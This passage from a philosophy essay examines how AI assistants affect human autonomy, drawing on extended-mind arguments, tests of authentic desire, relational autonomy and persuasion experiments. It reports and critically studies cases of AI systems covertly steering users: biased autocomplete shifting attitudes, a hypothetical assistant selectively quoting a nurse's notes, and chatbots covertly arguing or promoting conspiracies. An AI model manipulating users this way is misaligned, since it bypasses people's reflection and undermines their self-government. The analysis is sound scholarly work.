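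This argument shows whose autonomy is at stake, but it can't show that the person has any. Someone can feel fully in charge of a choice that another party arranged, much as the user of the smart tennis racket may feel that every stroke is their own. Tomczyk therefore adds that people remain autonomous only if they knowingly chose to start using the device and understood what it would do, or at least what risk they were taking.

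The other account comes from enactivism, which explains thinking through a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to define itself as a distinct individual, to be the source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by its own norms. The third condition explains why people with Parkinson's disease are not the agents of their tremors, which start inside the body but serve none of its goals. The conditions don't include having intentions or even a mind. A person working closely with a computer program can therefore form a single autonomous agent with it, though Tomczyk notes that the person enables the pair to meet the conditions.

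Observers also have some freedom to choose an agent's boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a newborn kitten acts when its mother moves it closer to keep it warm, because the movement comes from outside the kitten. Fred Cummins replied that if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside. That flexibility may help scientists who study coordination, but it makes the account a poor test of self-government. If the assistant's habits steered Nadia towards a management job, an observer could draw the boundary around both of them and call the steering internal.

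Tomczyk protects the person's responsibility by keeping intention inside the person. Mason Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, does almost the opposite, accepting that if brain, body and surroundings think together, the intentions behind an action may belong to a wider system in which the person is only one part. That seems to leave nobody in particular to hold responsible. But feminist critics of individualism had already argued that selves are never self-contained, because other people and social norms support or impair a person's agency. On this relational view, people hold one another responsible according to shared norms, which a person can meet without being the sole source of their own thoughts.

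A drawback of this solution is that it makes individual responsibility a special case of something communal. Cash thinks responsibility can rest in many places besides individual persons, so a developer or an employer may bear some of it too. The view does not by itself determine how much each should bear. It also implies that self-government depends partly on the surroundings a person happens to have. In a later paper, *Cognition without borders*, Cash raises political and ethical concerns about the unequal distribution of cognitive resources.

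### Devices that enlarge or diminish moral agency

A tool can also affect whether someone is fit to be held responsible at all. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) explore this through imagined users of AI extenders, most of which engineers could build with existing technology. They count someone as a moral agent if that person can choose freely, can judge what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and has the motivation and ability to act on that judgment. Self-government requires much the same capacities, although a self-governing person may use them to pursue bad values.

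| Capacity | A device that adds it | A device that takes it away |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing freely | Mari has severe borderline personality disorder, and a smart shirt helps her control her impulses | Reko's assistant plans his days until the choices are no longer his |
| Deliberating on moral reasons | Riku cannot read emotions, and a helmet tells him when he has upset someone | Jari's memory enhancer supplies events that never happened, and he reasons from them |
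| Being moved to act | Lisa is depressed, and a pump releases chemicals that raise her motivation at critical moments | Sari's "moral enhancer" takes over hard decisions, and she loses the motivation to act on them |

Riku gains most clearly, because he already wants to respond to other people's feelings and lacks only information about them. Lisa's case is more doubtful. Telakivi and colleagues themselves think motivation is harder to supply than information, and a pump that can make Lisa want to act could also make her want something she would reject on reflection.

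They also describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who means well but bullies his teammates during anxiety attacks. A smartwatch detects the signs of an attack and reminds him to calm down, which helps him behave as he already wanted to. Good behaviour now takes him less effort, so he might seem to deserve less credit for it, but effort is a poor measure of self-government.

Intuitively, Mari and her helpful shirt seem to make up a moral agent together, whereas Reko seems to be a moral agent whose harmful device gets in his way. Telakivi and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that a device can be part of someone's thinking without being part of them as an agent. On their view, a device belongs to the agent if it supplies one of the capacities for moral agency, but not if it suppresses one. Similarly, the smoker's craving is part of his mind but works against him as an agent.

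The problem with this view is that nobody can decide whether a device is part of the agent without first knowing whether it helps. Reko's assistant worked well at first and kept doing the same kind of planning after he lost control. Reclassifying it as an outside force records the harm but doesn't explain it. A better explanation would depend on whether Reko could still see what the assistant was deciding for him, and whether he could take those decisions back.

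### Unquestioning trust and the altered notebook

People have to be attentive to see what a tool decides, but the notebook conditions favour tools that people use without thinking about them. The less Otto questions the entries in his notebook, the better it qualifies as part of his mind, and the easier it becomes for someone else to control him through it. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in the notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd Street while Otto is asleep. When he next wants to visit the museum, he goes to 43rd Street. Nobody has pressured him, and he thinks he is following his own memory.

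Clowes and colleagues say that the intruder has changed one of Otto's beliefs. This is wrong if an entry counts as a belief only when Otto has endorsed it in the past, because he never accepted the new address. The forged entry would then not be part of his mind, but he would still walk to 43rd Street because he cannot tell which entries he wrote. The requirement would therefore give philosophers a reason to classify the entry differently, but it would not protect Otto.

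If Otto kept his notes online, an intruder could get to them even while he was awake. Clowes and colleagues also imagine a company, Mass Analytica, that stores such notes for many people and promises to anonymise them. It uses the notes to train a system that predicts which types of voter are susceptible to political influence. It plans to influence some of the people whose notes it holds, and removing their names from the notes would not protect them from this.

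If Otto checked every entry, he would be protected, but he could no longer use the notebook as a memory. It is more practical to trust a tool on each occasion while watching how it performs over time. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who doesn't question her navigation app when everything seems to be going well. Her trust is automatic but conditional, much like most people's trust in their own memory. It protects her from an app that sends her the wrong way, but not from one that sends her past an advertiser's shop on a route that looks normal.

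She could notice that only if she knew something about how the app chooses routes. Clowes and colleagues use the term "reflective transparency" for how well users can understand how a technology works and what influences it. They suggest that people might choose to rely only on tools that offer some of this. Many apps are effortless to use but reveal very little about how they work, so the ease that helps a tool become part of someone's mind can also conceal its maker's goals. Users can't be expected to understand a tool fully, since even the developers of language models understand them only in part, but they could still learn what it is designed to achieve, who pays for it and when it has changed.

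### An outdated habit and a hidden bias

A tool can undermine self-government even when nobody has tampered with it. Clowes and colleagues describe someone whose AI extender predicts their desires from a detailed record of past behaviour. The person goes on a diet and gives up takeaways, but the extender keeps showing special offers and pictures of a chicken dish, and eventually an unexpected pizza arrives. The record is accurate, since the dieter did want those meals. Requiring past endorsement excluded the forged address from Otto's mind, but it doesn't help here because it favours what the person used to want. The extender may adjust in time, but if the dieter gives in first, it records new evidence for its prediction. Sylvie Delacroix and Michael Veale worry that smart technologies will produce self-fulfilling prophecies of this kind, in which people gradually come to fit a system's predictions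 about them.

Records of past behaviour can also help people change. Millions of people use fitness trackers to set goals and follow their progress. The philosopher Michael Bratman associates human agency with planning, reflection and self-regulation, and Clowes and colleagues argue that a device that contributes to these can be part of what makes a person an agent. The dieter could use the same record of takeaways to learn when they are usually tempted. To do that, they need a way to tell the extender that they want to overcome the old pattern.

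Unlike the dieter, Janet, a recruitment consultant in another of their cases, may not know that something is wrong. She depends so heavily on an AI system for assessing candidates that it meets the criteria for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by a characteristic such as gender or ethnicity. The blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is only a tool, but if it is part of Janet, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, for which people normally have to answer. Clowes and colleagues compare her with Anna, an architect who works out her designs with software and deserves credit for them. By the same reasoning, Janet apparently deserves the blame for her rejections.

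The comparison between Anna and Janet is weaker than it looks. Anna directs the software and can judge each result against what she wants to build, while Janet may see only a score. People are also not always to blame for what their own brains produce, since mistakes and serious mental disorders can excuse them. Even if the system is only a tool, Janet could still be to blame, because she chose to rely on it and could have asked how it treated different groups. Her blame depends more on what she knew and could have found out than on whether the system is part of her mind.

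Janet's employer may also be responsible if it bought the system and told her to trust it. *Socializing Responsibility*, a chapter in *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that institutions can be responsible when individuals lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. It also disagrees with Tomczyk's first account, because it holds that several people or institutions can together form one responsible agent. Whoever is to blame, Janet has lost some self-government if she wants to judge candidates fairly, because the rejections she approved, taken together, conflict with that value. Seeing the pattern would give her a chance to correct it.

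### Changing an extender and changing a brain

An engineer who corrects the bias in Janet's system also changes how Janet judges people. If the system is part of her mind, the engineer seems to be operating on her mind. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes matter as much morally as interfering with the person. In 2016 J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos went further, arguing that if a smartphone has become part of someone's mind, deliberately destroying it could be as wrong as an assault on the brain.

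Vold and Hernández-Orallo apply the same reasoning to manufacturers. They write, in a passage that Clowes and colleagues quote, that on a strict interpretation of the extended mind, "modifying an AI extender should be compared to modifying the brain". Manufacturers would therefore need informed consent before they updated a product, discontinued it or looked at its data.

Clowes and colleagues respond with the example of an update that almost anyone would welcome. A basketball fan wears a display that supplies facts about the women's game. The manufacturer discovers a bug that sometimes produces wrong answers and fixes it without asking the fan, which changes what the fan believes. But the fan uses the display to get the facts right, so leaving the bug in place seems at least as bad as fixing it without permission.

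Asking permission would also create problems. The manufacturer would need a way to contact each user, but users' privacy may be best protected if the manufacturer knows nothing about them. If only users whose minds included the product had a right to be asked, the manufacturer would have to monitor how people used it to identify them. Refusing an update may not be a real option either, because it can leave a user open to attack or stop an app from working when the online services it depends on have changed.

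Updates can also do harm without changing any information. A new version of an app may keep every function but rearrange them, so that practised users can't do what they did easily the week before. Withdrawing a product can be worse. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, then abandons the prototype to develop a version that could help millions. The total benefit might justify that decision even though the early users would lose something they had come to depend on, but a strict right against interference with one's mind would forbid it.

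The bug fix is a problem for the comparison with brains. A surgeon who corrected a sleeping patient's false belief about basketball would wrong the patient, even if the patient would rather know the truth. The two cases differ partly because surgery invades the body. The rest of the difference might be that the display is not really part of the fan's mind, or that the fan has already agreed to corrections. People who rely on a product for accurate facts can reasonably expect its maker to fix factual errors, but they have not agreed to a change that makes a sponsor's team look better. Users can therefore consent to a class of changes in advance, if they and the manufacturer agree on what the product is for.

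### A silent update to Nadia's assistant

Suppose the company behind Nadia's assistant releases an update without telling her, and it fixes a bug that had attached some of her notes to the wrong month. She dictated the notes to have a reliable record, so she would presumably want the correction, just as the basketball fan would. But she may already have drawn conclusions from the wrong dates. If she decided last week that she had been tired of the ward since spring, and the notes she relied on were from the winter before, she has a reason to reconsider. A notice would give her the chance to do so, even though she has no objection to the fix.

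Now suppose the update leaves Nadia's notes alone but gives pay more weight when the assistant ranks careers. Before the update, she had given more weight to time with patients, so the specialist clinical job came first. When she asks again after the update, the management job comes first. The company may have made the change with good intentions, perhaps because most users preferred the new rankings. But pay has no correct weight in Nadia's life to restore, so her wish for an accurate record doesn't give the company permission to make this change.

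If Nadia reads the criteria, she can see that the weight on pay has gone up and change it back. If she accepts the ranking as readily as she accepts a report of her own words, she may conclude that she now cares more about money, when in fact the company changed the weight. Supporters of extended cognition could say that the company has altered how she thinks, while supporters of embedded cognition would say that it has altered a product she relies on. Clowes and colleagues point out that some of the ethical concerns remain whichever view one takes. Nadia's ignorance of why the answer changed is one of them.

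She would not learn either from a message that the assistant now gives better career advice. It would be more useful to show her the old and new rankings side by side, with the weights behind each, and let her keep the old ones. The assistant could do this when she next asks about her career. The company would not have to read her notes or find out whether the assistant had become part of her mind.

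## Whether values formed with an AI's help are the person's own

If Nadia's assistant shows her how much weight it puts on pay, she can change the weight back. A change in what she wants is harder to notice and undo. Suppose after two months of rankings and draft letters, she no longer sees the management job as giving up patients for better hours. She wants to manage, and would still want to if the pay stayed the same. Nothing in her early notes suggests this wish. She may have discovered something about herself or picked up the wish from the assistant.

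Procedural accounts have dominated the philosophical debate about such cases since the 1970s. On these accounts, a desire is a person's own if it passes the right process of reflection, whatever the desire is for. Wanting to manage and wanting to stay on the ward therefore have to pass the same test. Philosophers disagree about what the reflection has to establish.

### Four tests of a desire

Harry Frankfurt's test concerns how a person's desires fit together. People have desires about their own desires, as smokers do when they wish they didn't want to smoke. For Frankfurt, a desire is someone's own if they want it to move them to act and stand behind it wholeheartedly, with no reservations and no reason to keep deliberating. Nadia could check this by asking herself whether she is glad to want the job. Critics asked what makes the approving desire her own. If it needs a third desire to approve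 of it, the third needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment can end the series, and that stopping there isn't arbitrary if the person has no reservations.

Frankfurt's test ignores where desires come from, which exposes it to what philosophers call the problem of manipulation. A hypnotist could give Nadia both the wish to be a manager and wholehearted approval of that wish. She would pass the test even though the hypnotist chose her career.

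John Christman responded with a test based on a desire's history. In his 1991 version, a desire is someone's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. In his 2009 version, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it arose. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion. Christman also requires the person to be competent at reflecting. By this test, Nadia's wish is not hers if she would recoil from it on learning about the hypnotist.

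The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges Christman's 1991 test with the case of someone who endorses a desire but not the means by which others forced it on them. A daughter whose parents bullied her into nursing fails the test even if she now loves the work, because she would have resisted the bullying. Christman's 2009 version handles this case by tying alienation to the desire itself, so the daughter can resent what her parents did and still count the desire as her own.

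Paul Benson raises a more serious objection. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at everything but feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and who spends a lot of time and money trying to achieve it. Her upbringing ingrained the fashion industry's norms so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening, because she would have judged the process by standards it had given her.

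Marilyn Friedman holds that people are autonomous when they act on wants that they have reflectively endorsed and that express what they really care about. This reflection can involve emotions and need not be deliberate or even conscious. One way to check Nadia's wish would be to see whether it persists when it conflicts with other things she cares about, such as time with patients.

According to Diana Meyers, whether a person's values are their own depends on whether they have used the skills of finding out what they are like, deciding what to become, and directing their life accordingly. These skills require introspection and imagination. Meyers thinks upbringing can damage the ability to decide major matters, such as a career, but leave the ability to make everyday decisions intact. Nadia might be good at choosing interview slots and correcting letters, yet never have asked herself what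 kind of working life she wants.

### When the assistant also shapes the reflection

The hypnotist has finished by the time Nadia starts to reflect, but her assistant can take part in the reflection. If she asks it whether she really wants to be a manager, it will choose entries from two years of notes. It may bring back her colleague's compliment and leave out the week when meetings exhausted her. She will then reflect carefully on a poor selection. This could distort the result of any of the tests, because the assistant can supply the arguments that remove her reservations, the history she examines for signs of alienation, or the summary of what she cares about. It can also do the imagining that Meyers would have her do herself.

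Christman could answer that reflection of this kind is not competent. That seems right, but to apply this answer, Nadia would have to tell when the assistant is helping her reflect and when it is steering her, and she would have to do so using the same reflection that is in doubt. People have always faced a milder version of this problem with parents, priests and spouses. It is milder because one such adviser rarely keeps a person's records, compares their options and writes their letters all at once, and different advisers often disagree.

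An assistant can also strengthen reflection. Meyers praises education programmes that ask women to explore their feelings and imagine how women in other cultures live. Nadia would practise the same skill if an assistant asked her to picture a bad Tuesday as ward manager, but not if it described the day for her.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, worry that assistants will increasingly anticipate what people were about to do. Developers want users to recognise an assistant's actions as things they would or could have done themselves. This standard is easy to meet, because people could have done many things. Nadia may recognise herself in a draft saying that she has always enjoyed leading a team, but she might equally have recognised herself in one about her patience at the bedside.

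### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing suggest that people easily accept material an AI offers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side influenced both the posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the attitudes the writers reported in a survey afterwards.

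In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They gave 19 people the same kind of task, then interviewed them while replaying their writing sessions. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the earlier experiment. Suggestions appeared when writers paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they thought. The writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. On average, about 31% of their text came from the AI, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, because they spent so much time reading suggestions.

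The suggestions also affected the sentences people wrote themselves. People were more likely to write about a topic the assistant had suggested, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that the writers had accepted directly. One writer said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. The writers felt in control because they could change any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

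One of the writers came close to taking Christman's test. Watching the replay, the writer said, "I have deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it". The writer had looked at how the opinion arose and felt no alienation. But the researchers revealed only after the interviews that they had built the assistant to take a side, so the writer made this judgment without knowing an important fact about how the opinion arose.

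Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) gave some people that fact in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Their two experiments involved 2,582 people in total (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had less effect.

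In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

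A supporter of Christman could say that the people who learned of the bias kept their new opinions because they were not alienated from them. Or they may have believed the warning but seen no reason to reconsider because they thought the bias had not affected them. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Either explanation could be right, because the researchers measured people's opinions but not how they felt about the way they had formed them.

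### Open argument and covert argument

AI systems can also change people's minds by arguing with them openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

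AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to replies as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of their partner's claims were inaccurate, people were hardly more likely to feel it had made things up.

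Nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so people may be changing their minds with little reflection. But opinions people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the opinions AI produced lasted at least as well as those human persuaders produced. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month.

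In these studies, the researchers set up the arguments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

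This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could easily change its users' views over weeks of ordinary use. Ordinary chatbots may have even less influence, since most have no instructions to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear effect when researchers told a model to argue for a side, but none when it only gave information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has had an effect outside them.

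The covert chatbot study is less reassuring about Nadia. That chatbot could try to influence users only when they mentioned a particular economic policy, which many people seldom do. Nadia talks to her assistant about her work after her shifts and asks it for help with her career, so it has many more chances to influence her. The people in the autocomplete experiments also spent the whole task on the biased topic, which may be why covert influence had a larger immediate effect on them.

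### What a change of opinion leaves open

None of these experiments was designed to measure authenticity, and a shift of 12.9 points could come from either persuasion or manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. When someone changes their mind because of a good argument, the new opinion may be more their own than the old one, which they might have absorbed at school without examining it.

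People can't reliably tell from their own impressions whether an AI has informed or misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. This result is a particular problem for Frankfurt's test, which depends on how a person regards their own desire, because someone who has been misled may feel at least as much approval as someone who has been well informed.

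If someone's opinion doesn't shift, that doesn't prove it is their own either. An assistant that flatters its user may strengthen an opinion they would otherwise have outgrown, and an average shift of one point could hide large changes in a few people. Survey ratings may also reveal little about what someone cares about enough to act on. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Nadia's wish to manage would guide years of her life, so a shift of a few points on a policy scale is at best a distant comparison.

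### Reflecting without the assistant

If Nadia thought about her career with the assistant switched off, she would still have the wish that grew over two months of conversations, and the reasons she had learned to give for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people who saw a biased algorithm's judgments of faces became more biased themselves. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his. This would help with a single essay, since the first draft gives him something to compare later versions with, but it comes too late for a wish that has already formed.

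Talking to other people does more, partly because people argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. If Nadia's friend tells her she belongs on the ward, she will probably defend her wish and find out how good her reasons are. But the assistant drafts her reply to that friend, and if she sends it unchanged, the friend is arguing with the assistant. Friends also have interests of their own, and they may have put the same question to a similar assistant.

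Nadia could instead ask several AI systems, which differ in persuasiveness, for example. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If the systems gave her conflicting advice, she would learn that the first answer was not the only reasonable one. She would learn less if they agreed, because they may share a bias. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that most larger models lean slightly left on average, though they vary. If she gave every system the first assistant's summary of her notes, they would all start from the same selection from those notes.

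Warning people that a message is AI-generated seems too weak to protect them from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which these labels made policy messages no less persuasive, even though most people believed the labels. Teaching people about AI may work better, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection. Meyers would expect teaching to work better than labels because it may give people a skill rather than just a fact.

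### Nadia's wish to manage

Nadia needs to know how her wish arose to apply Christman's test to it. A useful record could be modeled on the replay tool that Bhat and colleagues built for their interviews. It would contain the rankings with their weights, the notes that the assistant quoted and the ones it passed over, the drafts with her own words marked, and the silent update that gave pay more weight.

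Suppose the record shows that Nadia covered for the ward manager for a week in May, dictated an excited note about it one evening and brought up the job herself the next day. The assistant helped her think it through, but her wish for the job came from something she did and enjoyed. She would be unlikely to feel alienated from that wish, and there is little reason to distrust her reaction.

Suppose there was no such week. The assistant quoted the compliment from Nadia's colleague in one ranking after another and left out her complaints about meetings. Then it drafted an application letter that said she had long wanted to lead a team. Nadia changed a few words and sent it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues list several ways writing can change attitudes, and one is that people infer what they believe from what they have written. Nadia may have inferred from the letter that she wanted to manage.

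If she stops wanting the job when she sees this, or feels that the assistant talked her into it, then on Christman's account the wish was not authentically hers. If she is annoyed with the assistant but still wants the job, Christman would count the wish as her own, like the daughter's love of nursing. This second conclusion is less certain, because the same two months may have shaped the standards she is judging by. People in the writing experiments were also comfortable with their new opinions. Feeling alienated from a wish is therefore strong evidence that it is not one's own, but the absence of that feeling is only moderate evidence that it is.

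Nadia can improve that evidence by spending a few days with a ward manager, including at the budget meeting, before she decides, and by answering her friend in her own words. This would test her wish against experiences and objections that the assistant did not select. If she still has the wish afterward, she has good reason to treat it as her own, even if she first read it in a draft.

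## What relational accounts require of dependence on an AI

People can endorse all their wishes and still leave somebody else in charge of their lives. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She doesn't defer to him in exchange for getting her way on other matters.

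On Frankfurt's account she governs herself, because she wants to defer and has no reservations about it. She may also pass Christman's test, if she could look back at the upbringing that taught her to defer and not feel alienated. Many feminist philosophers find it hard to accept that she governs herself. Relational accounts try to explain what she lacks by looking beyond her reflection to her dealings with other people. Nadia could likewise be glad that she wants the management job and that her assistant settles most things for her.

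### Causes and constituents of autonomy

On causal versions of relational autonomy, relationships build or damage the abilities people need to govern themselves. Parents, teachers and friends help a child learn to form a view and defend it, and a household that punishes disagreement can stunt the same ability. Autonomy consists in having these abilities, not in the relationships that shape them. On constitutive versions, some social conditions are part of autonomy, so people can lose it without any change in how they think.

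Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, illustrates constitutive accounts with two women from Oshana's work. Both come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but one lives in a society that gives her no way to leave. On a constitutive account, the woman who could leave is more autonomous because the power to leave is part of autonomy. The two would be equally autonomous if relationships mattered only as causes of autonomy.

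On a causal account, Nadia's dependence on her assistant harms her autonomy only if it weakens her abilities, which experiments can in principle measure. On a constitutive account, it could harm her autonomy even if she reasons as well as ever, because her autonomy also depends on who can change the assistant or cut her off from it.

### Self-respect and self-trust

Trudy Govier argues that people can't reflect for themselves unless they rely on their own judgment, which requires a sense of competence and worth that survives criticism. Benson describes an excitable, passionate woman who loses that sense because her husband, a physician, treats her as if she were mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical profession, so she concludes that she is incompetent. Her reasoning is intact, but Benson denies that she is autonomous, because she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for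 what she does. The Deferential Wife may have a similar problem if she doesn't think her wishes should decide anything.

An assistant could weaken users' self-trust without belittling them. Because it answers quickly and fluently, users who consult it about everything may come to think little of their own judgment. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, found that participants lacked a sense of ownership over their actions. The researchers concluded that people who habitually delegate parts of their lives for efficiency become passive observers of those lives. The study relies on participants' own perceptions, so it is better evidence of how they see themselves than of how AI affected them.

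Carolyn McLeod adds that self-trust has to be justified, since people can overestimate or underestimate their competence. If Nadia distrusts her grasp of pension rules and asks the assistant, she loses nothing. But she has worked on a surgical ward for eleven years, and if she gives up her view of ward work because the assistant expressed a different one more elegantly, she is underestimating herself.

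### Being ready to answer

Andrea Westlund proposes that people govern themselves if they are disposed to answer for their commitments when challenged by people who see things differently. The Deferential Wife would probably fail this test. If a friend asked her why she had moved, she would give her husband's reasons, and if the friend questioned those, she would have nothing to add.

Westlund allows that a person can defer to others and still govern herself. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one of them will listen and respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and only she governs herself in Westlund's sense. The account is constitutive because being answerable means seeing oneself as a possible partner in a conversation, but it doesn't favour any particular way of life.

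Critics think the test counts too many people as autonomous. Benson's student, who had absorbed the fashion industry's norms, could confidently defend her beauty treatments by appealing to them. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, responds by applying the test at several times, including when the choice first took shape. Her example is a college student who has chosen nursing and can explain why. Growing up, the student was praised by everyone for helping a sick sibling, her school counsellor pointed her the same way, and most of the nurses she met were women. She may not have been able to take other careers seriously then. Walsh concludes that the student's choice is autonomous to some degree, and that she can make it more so by considering the alternatives now.

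### Real power and limits on content

Oshana writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". In Oshana's account, people's autonomy depends on their circumstances, whatever they want. A medieval serf lacks autonomy, however content, because the lord of the manor controls the serf's routine affairs. A competent, newly freed prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back to prison.

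On strong substantive accounts, some choices can't be autonomous, whatever reflection led to them. Hill thinks the Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake by failing to treat herself as an equal. Others think her choice goes against her objective interests. The usual objection to these accounts is that someone can govern herself without governing herself well.

Content limits are also hard to apply to AI. They rule out choosing to be subservient to another person, and it is unclear whether someone who lets a program plan every meal and journey has made such a choice. Oshana's condition is more useful here because it concerns whether the person could take the planning back.

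### Preferences that adapt

People form adaptive preferences by unconsciously adjusting their wishes to the options they think they have. The social theorist Jon Elster explained them with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. He distinguished this from learning, in which someone finds out something about the grapes. Martha Nussbaum gives an example from India, where Vasanti, whose husband abused her, thought the abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot.

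Friedman disagrees with philosophers who treat adaptive preferences as the clearest case of wishes that are not a person's own. Friedman thinks a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious norms can pass the threshold for autonomy if she is acting on what she cares about most, though she is less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms. Uma Narayan describes women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India who live in relative seclusion. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they also mention the standing it gives them. They recognize that their options are bad and have weighed them.

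Prunkl (2024), in *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, identifies adaptive preference formation as a challenge from AI that has received much less attention than manipulation. Suppose Nadia's assistant searches only the large job sites, which rarely list specialist clinical posts. After months of empty results, she says she never much wanted one. If she changed her mind because she learned that these posts involve more night shifts than she can bear, that is ordinary learning. If she stopped wanting one to spare herself disappointment, she has formed an adaptive preference. She can find out which by looking at a real vacancy and noticing whether her interest comes back.

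### Khader's objection

Khader is a feminist critic of constitutive accounts, such as Oshana's, that make fair social conditions part of autonomy. She does not target Westlund's account, because it requires a disposition in the person, not a just society. Khader points out that the concept of autonomy is used to protect people from paternalism. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they lose that protection while people with more power keep it.

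Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour who straightens her hair, dresses expensively and takes care to seem agreeable. This helps her get good cases and promotions, but it may also reinforce the expectation that women like her should do the same. An outsider could mistake her behaviour for a failure of self-government when she has judged her situation correctly. Someone who stopped her in the name of autonomy would take away something she relies on, and perhaps enjoys, without changing what her colleagues expect.

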